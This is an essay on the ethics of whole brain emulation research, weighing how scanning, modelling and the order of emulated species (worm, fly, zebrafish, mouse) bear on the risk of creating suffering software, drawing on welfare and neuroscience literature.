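# Ordering and designing brain emulation research to reduce the risk of suffering

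## What brain emulation is and how it could cause suffering

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software so closely that the program works internally as the brain did. Neuroscientists want emulations so they can study how circuits produce perception and memory, and clinicians want to test treatments on them. Other people hope for a form of survival after death, or for artificial intelligence with an architecture like our own. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The most advanced work is on the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish, and mice and other mammals would probably come before humans.

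Brain emulation research could cause suffering because a faithful copy of a mouse's brain may, like the mouse, be sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. If so, a sentient being would experience the trial runs, and in the early ones its brain would be badly copied.

### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. In the roadmap, a simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also matches the internal causal steps that produce them, at some suitable level of description.

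They put the idea in symbols. Treat the brain as a state x that changes from moment to moment under a rule f, given inputs I, and that produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X, a rule F for updating that state and a rule G for producing outputs simulates the brain if, given a nearly matching starting state and the same inputs, its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain only if F also matches the brain's own update rule f when the model's states are translated one-to-one into the brain's. This extra condition excludes models that produce the right outputs by applying a clever output rule to unrelated machinery. Taken strictly, the definition would make brains impossible to emulate, since they very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, which cause almost identical starting states to drift apart. Sandberg and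 Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise a living brain tolerates, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation would find the memory trace, or report that there was none.

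Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from high-level information processing down to quantum interactions. Most participants at their workshop expected the level needed to lie between level 4, at which a model tracks the spikes and synapses of individual neurons, and level 6, which adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Emulation is feasible only if there is some level between the atom and the brain whose behaviour does not depend on the fine detail beneath it, as the logic of a computer does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation.

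Loose use of the word is already causing trouble. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a digital fly whose body moved under the control of a model of a fly's brain. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, by its chief executive (Andregg, 2026), listed what the model contains: the graph of connections, a weight for each connection based on its number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires. The model therefore has a real fly's wiring but generic neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues require much more of even a "minimal brain emulation", including diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that retune whole circuits. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objected to talk of an upload and called for careful definitions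 and success criteria. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported that within two weeks of the announcement other researchers had used a network with a worm's wiring to drive a digital fly body, so lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain model is accurate.

### From tissue to running program

To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it, interpret the scans to build a model, and then run the model. For now, scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. They need this resolution because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less.

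Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron through the stack of sections and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. It is harder to determine how strong each synapse is and how readily each neuron fires, because electron microscopy reveals little of the chemistry that determines these values. Recordings of activity in living brains help because modellers can adjust the values until the model fires as the recorded neurons did. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording as a separate capability, alongside mapping and modelling. Without recordings, modellers must guess the values from structure, and many remain undetermined.

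A computer runs the model by updating every simulated neuron in small time steps. The emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings, or it has nothing to sense or move. When the brain drives the body and receives signals from it, the set-up is called a closed loop.

Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this an advantage. A complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules for how they change could be enough, and researchers might have both without knowing how they give rise to consciousness. But this is a risk to welfare, because a team could build an emulation that feels and have no theory that would help them notice. The guesswork in interpretation also means that early versions will contain errors nobody intended.

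### Whether software can feel

The fly model falls well short of the 2025 standard, but even its makers do not rule out that it has experiences. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg as saying that nobody knows what the fly's experience is and that the company takes the possibility seriously. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether such a model could experience anything.

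Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of its causal role, whatever material it occurs in. Damage causes it, it interacts with fears and wishes, and it leads to wincing and avoidance. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists require the right causal relations among internal states, while behaviourists require only the right behaviour. The diary model doesn't meet the functionalist requirement, but a working emulation meets it by construction, provided it models the brain at the level of detail that matters.

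Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, state that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who asks us to imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that receive and send the same signals. Her behaviour never changes, including what she says about her experience. If chips cannot support experience, then hers must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced or fade away while she still sincerely reports vivid pains and colours. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her experience survives the replacement.

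That works only for someone who accepts that a chip could do everything that matters about a neuron, and people who tie consciousness to biology do not. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) relays the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, and on the specific hardware that does it. A model of spikes and connection strengths would then leave out what matters, and an emulation would have to include detail below the level of the neuron to have a chance of feeling anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further, arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation, in an essay that won the 2025 Berggruen Prize, according to the news roundup *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*.

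If Seth is right, adding detail to an emulation would not make it conscious, because even a perfect model of metabolism does not metabolise anything. The philosopher John Searle made the general point in 1980 that nobody expects a computer model of a rainstorm to leave anyone wet. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes does carry them out, since a simulated calculator really adds. Much of the disagreement is over whether pain is more like wetness, which a simulation does not produce, or more like addition, which it does.

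Integrated information theory also implies that emulations on conventional computers would not be conscious, but for a different reason. Its founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the degree to which a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. This quantity, called Φ (phi), depends on the causal structure of the hardware, not on the program it runs. In a conventional computer, each transistor affects only a few others at a time and the processor works through its instructions in sequence, so Φ is tiny. Tononi and Christof Koch, the theory's other leading advocate, conclude that even a perfect emulation of a human brain on such a machine would feel nothing. They do not extend this conclusion to all hardware. A machine whose physical units affected one another as neurons do could have a high Φ,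 so under the theory, whether an emulation is conscious could depend on the chip it runs on. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it lets a system have arbitrarily much or little consciousness regardless of its psychological capacities, a consequence its defenders accept.

An emulation's behaviour will not show whether it suffers. An accurate emulation of a mouse will squeal when someone pinches its simulated tail, whether functionalists, Seth or Tononi turn out to be right. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg hoped we could learn more from a human emulation by asking it whether it was conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy of a person would answer as the person would on any of these theories, and the animal emulations will already have been run by the time there is a human one to ask.

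### Sandberg's precaution

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed that researchers facing this uncertainty should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, they would regard anything that is cruel to a real mouse as cruel to an emulated one.

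He told Live Science that he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, and that it is better to be safe than sorry. Precaution wastes some effort if the emulation feels nothing, but neglecting it causes real and possibly very great harm if the emulation does feel. Precaution can also be easy. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg pointed out that a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which no drug does as cleanly.

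Under the rule, any doubt about an animal's sentience also applies to its emulation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards *C. elegans* as a priority for investigation but not as a "sentience candidate", according to a blog post, *The edge of sentience in AI*. An emulated worm would start with the same status. Evidence can also override the rule. When Ars Technica asked what might show that an emulation was not conscious, Sandberg suggested internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's. He also suggested the equivalent of an epileptic seizure, though he thought that was closer to something worrying.

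He was right to hesitate, because a poor copy loses protection under this test, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger expects the harm to occur in poor copies. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reproduces a passage in which Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to human infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. The machines would also have deficits and experience them, and they would have no representative on any ethics committee. Sandberg's rule offers little help with a half-working model, which is harder to judge than a plainly broken one that probably feels nothing.

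The main objection to the precaution is that it may protect things that feel nothing. If Seth is right, or if Tononi is right and the emulation runs on an ordinary computer, patients would wait longer for the research in order to protect a program with no inner life. Michael Cook, in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, argues that if beings earn respect in proportion to their consciousness, software could end up with enforceable rights, and that this absurd result should make us doubt the premise. That persuades only readers who already find the result absurd. Cook's point about the drawbacks for research is stronger. He observes that an emulated hamster is useful for studying the pain or nausea a drug causes as long as it can suffer. Researchers who removed its pain would lose that data, but if they kept it, Sandberg's rule would require the same restraint as with a live hamster.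 Sandberg himself foresees failed emulations of human brains that nobody is allowed to switch off and that tie up resources as "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure.

These drawbacks are a reason to keep precautions in proportion to the risk, but not to ignore it. Using a simulated painkiller in an experiment that is not about pain takes almost no resources, so it is worthwhile even if the chance of sentience is slim. Banning a whole line of research needs a much stronger justification.

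### The factors of welfare risk

Weighing protection against risk requires some way to break the risk up. Welfare risk is the chance that a run causes bad experiences, taken together with how bad, how long and how many they would be. As a product:

welfare risk = chance of sentience × chance that the experience is bad × intensity × subjective time × number of copies

Several of these terms appear in Bostrom and Shulman's list of ways the quantity and quality of experience can vary. Subjective time is the time that passes for the emulated being, if it has experiences, measured in simulated seconds rather than on the laboratory clock. The number of copies includes repeat runs, which are easy to overlook because they are so easy to make. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* counts fast, exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. The chance that the experience is bad includes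 the risks from faulty scans, wrong parameters and monotonous surroundings. Chomanski adds that researchers who cannot tell whether their creation is conscious cannot stop its suffering, which lets a small error continue for a long time.

The product is a way to keep track of the factors, not a measurement. Intensity has no unit, and the two probabilities are judgements on which sensible people will differ widely. Multiplying by the number of copies also assumes that each copy adds experience. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, but someone who thinks exact duplicates add nothing would drop that factor for identical runs.

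Bostrom and Shulman's view is useful for comparing experiments. Suppose a laboratory can run either one copy of an emulated mouse or a hundred copies, in each case for one simulated hour under the same conditions. On their view, the larger plan carries a hundred times the welfare risk. The chance of sentience and the intensity of any pain are unknown, but they are the same in both plans and so cancel. They do not cancel when the comparison is between an emulated fly and an emulated mouse, so the planner has to argue about them.

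The expected number of sufferers can also mislead. If each of a thousand identical copies has a one per cent chance of suffering, the expected number is ten. But the copies share the same brain and the same faults, so if their surroundings also match, either all of them will suffer or none will.

| Factor | Design choices that act on it |
|---|---|
| Chance of sentience | Which animal to emulate; an isolated circuit or a whole brain; simulated anaesthesia |
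| Chance that the experience is bad | Quality of the scan and the parameters; the body and surroundings in the closed loop |
| Intensity | Simulated painkillers; depth of anaesthesia |
| Subjective time | Speed, pauses and length of the run |
| Number of copies | Limits on parallel and repeated runs |

Some choices affect two factors at once. Isolating a circuit from the rest of its brain makes it less likely that anyone is there to suffer, but it also removes the circuit's normal input, which could make any remaining experience worse. Testing small-animal emulations for consciousness narrows the range of defensible estimates of the first factor but doesn't directly lower any of the five. Review checkpoints are points fixed in advance at which work stops until a named body has examined specified evidence. They can affect all five factors because the reviewers can refuse to allow a larger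 animal, a longer run or more copies.

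## Choosing which animal to emulate next

The choice of animal largely determines how likely an emulation is to be able to suffer. It also affects how intense the suffering could be and how many copies a laboratory can afford to run. Researchers may face this choice soon. The Allen Institute in Seattle reported in May 2026 that scientists think full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly could be three to eight years away, and a human emulation a few decades away.

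### The order in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom split the work into two phases. In the first, researchers develop scanning, interpretation and simulation, and find out how much detail they need. The second begins once they have an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model with little human help. From then on, the main task is to apply the pipeline to larger and larger brains. The emulations come in this order:

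1. A partial emulation, such as a retina or an invertebrate ganglion.
2. A eutelic animal, meaning one whose nervous system has the same fixed set of cells in every individual. *C. elegans* is the usual example.
3. An invertebrate that learns, such as a snail or an insect.
4. A small mammal, such as a mouse or a rat, to show that the method copes with mammalian anatomy.
5. A large mammal, to show how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process and to investigate safety.
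6. A human who can interact with others.

Sandberg and Bostrom treat the worm as optional, since a team might be able to start with a more complex invertebrate. For an invertebrate that can learn, they propose training the animal, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation still has the trained response. The choice of training matters for welfare. If a fly has learned to flee an odour paired with electric shocks, researchers must expose its emulation to that odour to check whether the memory survived. Training the fly with sugar instead allows the same test without frightening the emulation.

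This order rests on practical grounds rather than ethics, which the Oxford workshop behind the roadmap deliberately set aside. Sandberg and Bostrom weighed how much biologists already knew about an animal, how many people studied it, whether funders would pay, and how easily researchers could work with its neurons. They thought freshwater snails and fruit flies more promising than the worm, whose neurons are so small that electrical recordings are scarce. Sloat reports in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that Sandberg expects pond snails and fruit flies to come first, followed by vertebrates such as mice. Zanichelli and colleagues, who also leave ethics out, recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies because those animals are tractable and because a validated small emulation would help justify the cost of emulating a mammal.

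The welfare argument supports the same order for a different reason. The earliest emulations will probably contain the most mistakes. If those mistakes occur in an animal that feels little or nothing, they cause little or no suffering, and the team can correct them before emulating an animal that almost certainly feels. The argument assumes that emulating smaller animals carries less risk of suffering and that what a team learns from them applies to larger ones.

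Lessons from emulating simpler animals may not carry over well to mice, especially lessons from the worm. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that it is hard to extrapolate from worms to other animals. Larval zebrafish have spiking neurons and a vertebrate brain, so a mouse team would learn more from emulating them, but they are also more likely than worms to feel pain.

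Emulating a mouse, an animal whose sentience few people doubt, will also introduce new kinds of mistakes. In smaller animals, researchers can fit the model to recordings from much of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no method for recording every neuron in a mouse at once, so a mouse team will have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry.

### Size and sentience in five animals

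*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers five animals. The synapse figures below for the worm and the fly come from its web edition. For the mouse, the web edition gives only a density, about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Multiplying that by the brain's volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres gives a little over 200 billion synapses. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the density matches a count from visual cortex and most of a mouse's neurons lie elsewhere.

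| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Evidence of sentience in the living animal | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (adult) | About 300 | About 6,200 | Weak: learns to avoid harmful cues; hunger changes the risks it takes | Behavioural experiments |
| Zebrafish (larva, 5–7 days) | About 100,000 | No full count yet | Moderate: learns to avoid shocks; painkillers reduce its response to acid. Stronger in adult fish | Behavioural and drug experiments |
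| Fruit fly (adult) | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Substantial but disputed: adult flies as a group meet 6 of 8 pain criteria | Review of more than 300 insect studies |
| Mouse (adult) | About 70 million | Roughly 200 billion | Strong, with little dispute | Comparative anatomy, drug and behavioural experiments |
| Human (adult) | About 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | As good as certain | People's own reports |

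The fly's score comes from eight criteria that Jonathan Birch and colleagues drew up for a British government review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The first is that the animal has nociceptors, the receptors that detect damage. This is not enough alone, because an animal can detect damage and pull away without feeling anything. The next two are that its brain has regions that combine information from several senses, and that pathways link the nociceptors to those regions. The fourth is that painkillers or the body's own chemicals change the animal's response to harm. The last four are that the animal weighs harm against reward, tends the site of a wound, learns about harm in ways that go beyond simple conditioning, and seeks out a painkiller when injured.

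*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied these criteria to adults and juveniles of six insect orders. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) reports that adult flies and cockroaches met six criteria, and adult bees, wasps and ants met four. Some of the behaviour is hard to dismiss as reflex. Bumblebees put up with unpleasant heat to reach sugar water, and they made similar choices when only the cues for heat and sugar were present, so they were relying on memory. Fruit flies avoided light less after receiving a compound that reduces anxiety in vertebrates.

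Some evidence also points against insect pain. Injured honeybees did not take more morphine than healthy ones, and according to an often-repeated anecdote, insects put full force on a damaged leg. Crump and colleagues answer that insects lack opioid receptors and that wounded soldiers sometimes keep fighting. Both replies are fair, but neither is evidence that insects feel pain. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, by a philosopher who works on insect welfare, calls the apparent evidence for sentience "uncomfortably strong" and points out that no theory of sentience is accepted widely enough to justify dismissing it.

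Scores partly reflect which animals scientists have studied, so six out of eight does not mean a 75 per cent chance of sentience. Flies and cockroaches both include species often used in laboratories. Crump and colleagues found no adult insect that had convincingly failed a criterion when tested, so the gap between the scores of flies and bees may reflect missing experiments.

The best-known work on pain in fish began in 2003, when Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of rainbow trout. The trout rocked from side to side and took much longer to feed again than trout injected with salt water, and those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Morphine reduced these reactions. Sneddon later found that zebrafish normally preferred a furnished chamber to a bare one, but those injected with acid moved to the bare one if its water contained a painkiller.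 Sceptics such as the neuroscientist Brian Key argue that pain requires a layered cortex, which fish lack.

Most of this evidence comes from adult fish, and the emulation projects use larvae. But five-day-old zebrafish swim less in dilute acid, and painkillers in the water counteract this. Zanichelli and colleagues note that larvae also learn to avoid places where they have received shocks. European law on animal experiments protects fish larvae once they can feed independently. Zebrafish reach that stage at about five days, roughly the age at which researchers record their brain activity.

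*The edge of sentience in AI* attributes Birch's low ranking of *C. elegans* to his view that it does little more than respond to stimuli. But in 2016 Dipon Ghosh and colleagues found that hungry worms crossed a ring of concentrated sugar solution more readily than fed worms when there was an attractive food odour outside it. Worms avoid the solution because it dries them out, so this looks like a simple version of weighing harm against reward. If an animal with 300 neurons can do this, either the worm deserves more concern or such trade-offs are weaker evidence of sentience than they seem, in flies as well as worms.

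The mouse is a much easier case. It shares with humans the main brain structures involved in pain, and researchers use mice and rats to develop painkillers for people. Rats with arthritis drink more of a solution containing an opioid than healthy rats do.

The "welfare ranges" that the research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 are the closest thing to a common scale. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst experiences it can have, relative to a human's. The researchers collected evidence on about 90 traits, such as learning from punishment, ran several models of how those traits bear on welfare, and multiplied the results by a probability of sentience. Their median estimates, with a human at 1, were 0.515 for pigs, 0.089 for carp, 0.071 for bees, 0.056 for salmon and 0.013 for black soldier flies. They did not cover mice, zebrafish, fruit flies or worms,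 and each figure is highly uncertain. The estimates are informed judgements, but they are still more useful than a planner's unstated hunch because they are explicit.

### Does a larger brain suffer more?

Neuron counts are an appealing shortcut because researchers already have them, and across these five animals they roughly match the evidence on sentience. An animal with a larger brain can have more kinds of experience, such as dread of tomorrow's injection, and an injury may hurt more if more neurons respond to it.

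Most neurons may have nothing to do with suffering. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, holds about 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons and 69 billion of the human's 86 billion. People born without a cerebellum have trouble moving and often with speech or thinking, but they are plainly conscious. Not counting the cerebellum, a mouse has about 130 times as many neurons as a fly, rather than 500 times. Elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but few people conclude that an elephant's pain counts three times as much. An adult zebrafish has about a hundred times as many neurons as a larva, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that its pain is a hundred times worse.

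Published estimates of welfare range also aren't proportional to neuron count. Rethink Priorities estimated a slightly larger welfare range for bees than for salmon, although a honeybee has about a million neurons, far fewer than a salmon. A fruit fly has about one neuron for every 600,000 in a human brain. If welfare range were proportional to neuron count, the fruit fly's would be thousands of times smaller than the estimate for the black soldier fly, which is 0.013 of a human's.

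Neuron count is a reasonable rough guide to the chance that an animal is sentient when the counts differ as much as a worm's and a mouse's. There is little support for using it to measure how intense an animal's experiences are.

### When many flies outweigh one mouse

Small brains take few computing resources to emulate, so researchers could run many at once, which could undo the welfare argument for starting with them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in all. At the same rate, a fly emulation would need 2 to 4 gigabytes, so the memory for one mouse would hold 500 flies. A fly neuron has fewer synapses than a mouse neuron, so if synapses take up most of the memory, the number of flies would be closer to 4,000.

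A scan leaves many values undetermined, so a team will want to try thousands of variants of the emulation to see which behaves like the animal. The following invented figures illustrate how this affects welfare risk. They assume that software can feel, and any doubt about that lowers the figures in both columns by the same proportion.

| Factor | One emulated mouse | One emulated fly |
|---|---|---|
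| Chance of sentience | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the experience is bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intensity (mouse = 1) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Subjective time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Welfare risk per copy | 0.4 | 0.0005 |

Emulating one mouse carries as much risk as emulating 800 flies for the same length of time. Running 10,000 variants of the fly for an hour each therefore carries 12.5 times the risk of running one mouse for an hour. Because the variants differ, this is true even if identical copies add no experience.

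The result depends heavily on intensity. If intensity is proportional to neuron count, a fly's intensity is 0.002 and it takes 4,000 flies to match the mouse. The copy-number objection is then weak, because a computer full of flies carries at most about the same risk as the same computer running one mouse. At an intensity of 0.01, the full computer carries between 0.6 and 5 times the mouse's risk. Under the published welfare ranges, about 40 flies are enough to match the mouse, if a mouse is like a pig and a fruit fly is like a black soldier fly. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think intensity falls slowly as brains get smaller.

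Some planners will reject this multiplication because they give little weight to small chances of large harms. They would still choose the flies, since on the invented figures there is a 90% chance that flies are not sentient and all 10,000 runs harm nobody, whereas the mouse is probably sentient. This attitude to risk is defensible, but it becomes harder to defend if the laboratory keeps adding flies because each one seems not to matter.

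The objection also rests on the wrong comparison if it presents flies and mice as alternatives, because a team that starts with flies usually intends to emulate mice later. The fly runs therefore add a risk of suffering, which they must offset by reducing the mouse runs needed. On the figures above, 10,000 fly-hours are worthwhile if they save at least 13 hours of equally risky mouse runs. Debugging a team's first mammal emulation could easily take more than 13 hours of runs, so the fly work could save that much if its lessons apply to mice.

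The best response is to still emulate the fly before the mouse, but to limit the number of emulated flies. Crump and colleagues recommend that researchers working with live insects use only the minimum number necessary to detect an effect, and the same rule suits emulations. It matters more for emulations because copying them is much easier than breeding flies. Oversight will also be harder for emulations of small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost from 100 million dollars to billions and to need a large central facility, which a regulator could inspect. Worm models already run on consumer hardware, and a regulator could not inspect everyone able to run one.

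### The gap between fly and mouse

The mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly, roughly 4,000 times as many synapses and about 10,000 times the brain volume. The increase in neurons from worm to fly is nearly as large, about 470-fold, but most people would consider both animals much less likely to be sentient than the mouse. A project that moves from fly to mouse goes from an animal whose sentience is seriously disputed to one whose sentience hardly anyone doubts.

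Other animals could fill the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues list bees, ants, cockroaches and *Danionella*, a genus of tiny fish, among the relevant species they did not cover. Honeybees and cockroaches have around a million neurons. An adult *Danionella* has roughly 650,000 and stays transparent for life, so researchers can image its brain activity. Ordinary zebrafish become too pigmented for this after a week or two, but an adult has 10 million neurons, which would make it a natural last step before the mouse. Going from fly to *Danionella* to adult zebrafish to mouse would involve no jump in neuron count larger than about fifteenfold.

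Emulating more intermediate species before the mouse may not improve welfare, because each animal may be sentient and its emulation will have faults of its own. Adding two species of fish makes sense only if it spares the mice more harm than the fish suffer. The case for *Danionella* is good because it is a vertebrate in which researchers could still check a model's predictions against recordings from much of the brain. A team could practise inferring function from structure in *Danionella*, score its predictions, and delay emulating the mouse until they were good enough. The case for the adult zebrafish is weaker because researchers could check much less of its brain this way. Bees would add another insect that welfare researchers already worry about, and would teach little about vertebrates. Models of parts of the mouse brain could serve some of the same purpose without emulating a whole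 animal.

Planners can't count on technical difficulty to slow the transition from simple animals to complex ones. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that its pace depends on which technology matures last. If computers are the bottleneck, emulated animals will grow more complex gradually as machines improve, and society will have time to adjust. If the bottleneck is scanning resolution, interpretation or neural modelling, computers will already be powerful enough when someone solves it, and even a small project could move quickly to complex animals.

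The present situation looks closer to the sudden case. Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models as severely short of data, while researchers have already run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large computer clusters. Collecting the data for a mouse will be slow, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain within five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes working in parallel. Nobody could do that unnoticed, so the first mouse scan should come with years of warning. Once the scan is finished, anyone with the files and enough memory could run an emulation of the mouse without further warning.

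### Ordering by size or by evidence

Ordering by neuron count and ordering by evidence of sentience both place the worm before the fly and the zebrafish larva, and the mouse after them. The two orderings differ only on whether the fly or the larva comes first. The larva has fewer neurons, so a strict ordering by neuron count puts it before the fly. But it is a vertebrate, it responds to painkillers, and it will grow into an animal with a better claim to feel pain than any insect. Rethink Priorities' welfare range estimate for carp, a relative of the zebrafish, is about seven times its estimate for the black soldier fly. Given that the difference in neurons is small and that researchers already have complete fly connectomes, the fly should come before the larva.

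This is a close call, and the evidence for flies is strong enough that nobody should assume emulating them is harmless. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* notes that flies score higher on Birch's criteria than some animals covered by the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which includes crabs and lobsters but no insects. The law is therefore a poor guide to which animals to emulate first. Crump and colleagues likewise advise against a blanket policy of replacing vertebrates with insects in experiments.

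If planners first emulate the animals that score lowest on evidence of sentience, they will start with animals that nobody has studied. Crump and colleagues note that scientists have barely investigated beetles for signs of pain, so a beetle might look like a safer choice than a fly only because no one has done the experiments. A planner should count a criterion against sentience only if researchers have tested the animal and it has failed. Otherwise, the planner should use the score of the nearest well-studied relative, which for a beetle means treating it much like a fly until researchers have tested it.

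## What the worm and fly projects show about starting small

Nobody had emulated a worm or a fly by late 2026. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years and one of a whole adult fly brain since 2024, and they have built simulations of both animals that reproduce some of their behaviour. This record matters for planning a mouse emulation because the argument for starting small assumes that teams finish the small steps and learn from them before they take a large one.

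### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The biologist John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, after tracing its 302 neurons by eye through electron microscope images of several worms. Like other connectomes, it doesn't show how strong the synapses are or how the neurons fire. It also doesn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit, or signals that bypass synapses. Worm neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can reach cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. When researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the rest, the wiring was a poor guide to which others responded.

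Modellers have filled these gaps by guessing or by fitting. OpenWorm's volunteers began building a digital worm in 2011. In 2024, a Beijing laboratory published BAAIWorm, which simulates 136 of the worm's neurons inside a body that moves towards food. Its makers adjusted the connections until the correlations between the neurons' activity resembled those in recordings, but many different sets of connections could pass that test. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint that used the worm's wiring, called the record of worm behaviour models "largely unsatisfying".

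In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) attribute the difficulty of modeling the whole worm to inadequate data. Biologists now know which genes each of the worm's cells expresses, and they can record and stimulate single neurons throughout its nervous system. But the datasets are too small to support such a model, and they come from different animals. If a model with one worm's wiring fails to match another worm's activity, researchers can't tell whether the model is wrong or the worms differ.

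They propose collecting all the data from the same worms, and from many of them. While a worm is alive, researchers would activate individual neurons with light and image the responses of all the others, to measure how the neurons affect one another. They would then preserve that worm and physically swell its tissue, a technique called expansion microscopy, to map its wiring and the molecules in each cell. With enough worms, they could work out which mix of molecules produces which electrical behaviour. To check the resulting model, they would remove an ion channel from it and compare it with a living worm that lacks the same channel.

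In October 2025 this was still a plan, although the mapping and recording tools already worked across the worm's whole nervous system. A mouse team would have little use for the parameters of a worm's neurons, but the method could help it a great deal, because the worm is the cheapest animal in which to test whether anyone can infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

### A fly brain built from wiring

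Work on the fly went ahead without a finished worm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult female fly's brain into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They built it in four steps:

1. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome, about 50 million synapses in all.
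2. They decided which neurons excite and which inhibit. Software had already inferred from the microscope images which transmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, they labelled it inhibitory, and otherwise excitatory. The excitatory group therefore includes the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7 per cent of the total, although these chemicals often retune circuits instead of simply exciting them.
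3. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for firing, called leaky integrate-and-fire.
4. They set one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse, and took all the others from earlier work on flies.

Under the firing rule, each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input g, which fades quickly. With time in milliseconds:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20,  dg/dt = −g / 5

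When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two neurons if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The equations imply that a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so neurons usually need many inputs close together in time. No neuron in the model fires until the experimenter stimulates some of them.

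Shiu and colleagues mainly studied feeding. They stimulated sugar-sensing neurons and found that activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. At the highest rate of stimulation, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded. They then stimulated or silenced the most responsive neurons one by one to predict which of them trigger feeding and which are necessary for it. To test such predictions, they bred flies in which light switches a chosen type of neuron on or off.

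Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to guess. Earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neuron attracts flies to weak salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the team switched them on in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar solution less often. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons each have dozens of synapses onto the same cell, but the model predicted that only one group would drive it strongly. Imaging in living flies confirmed this.

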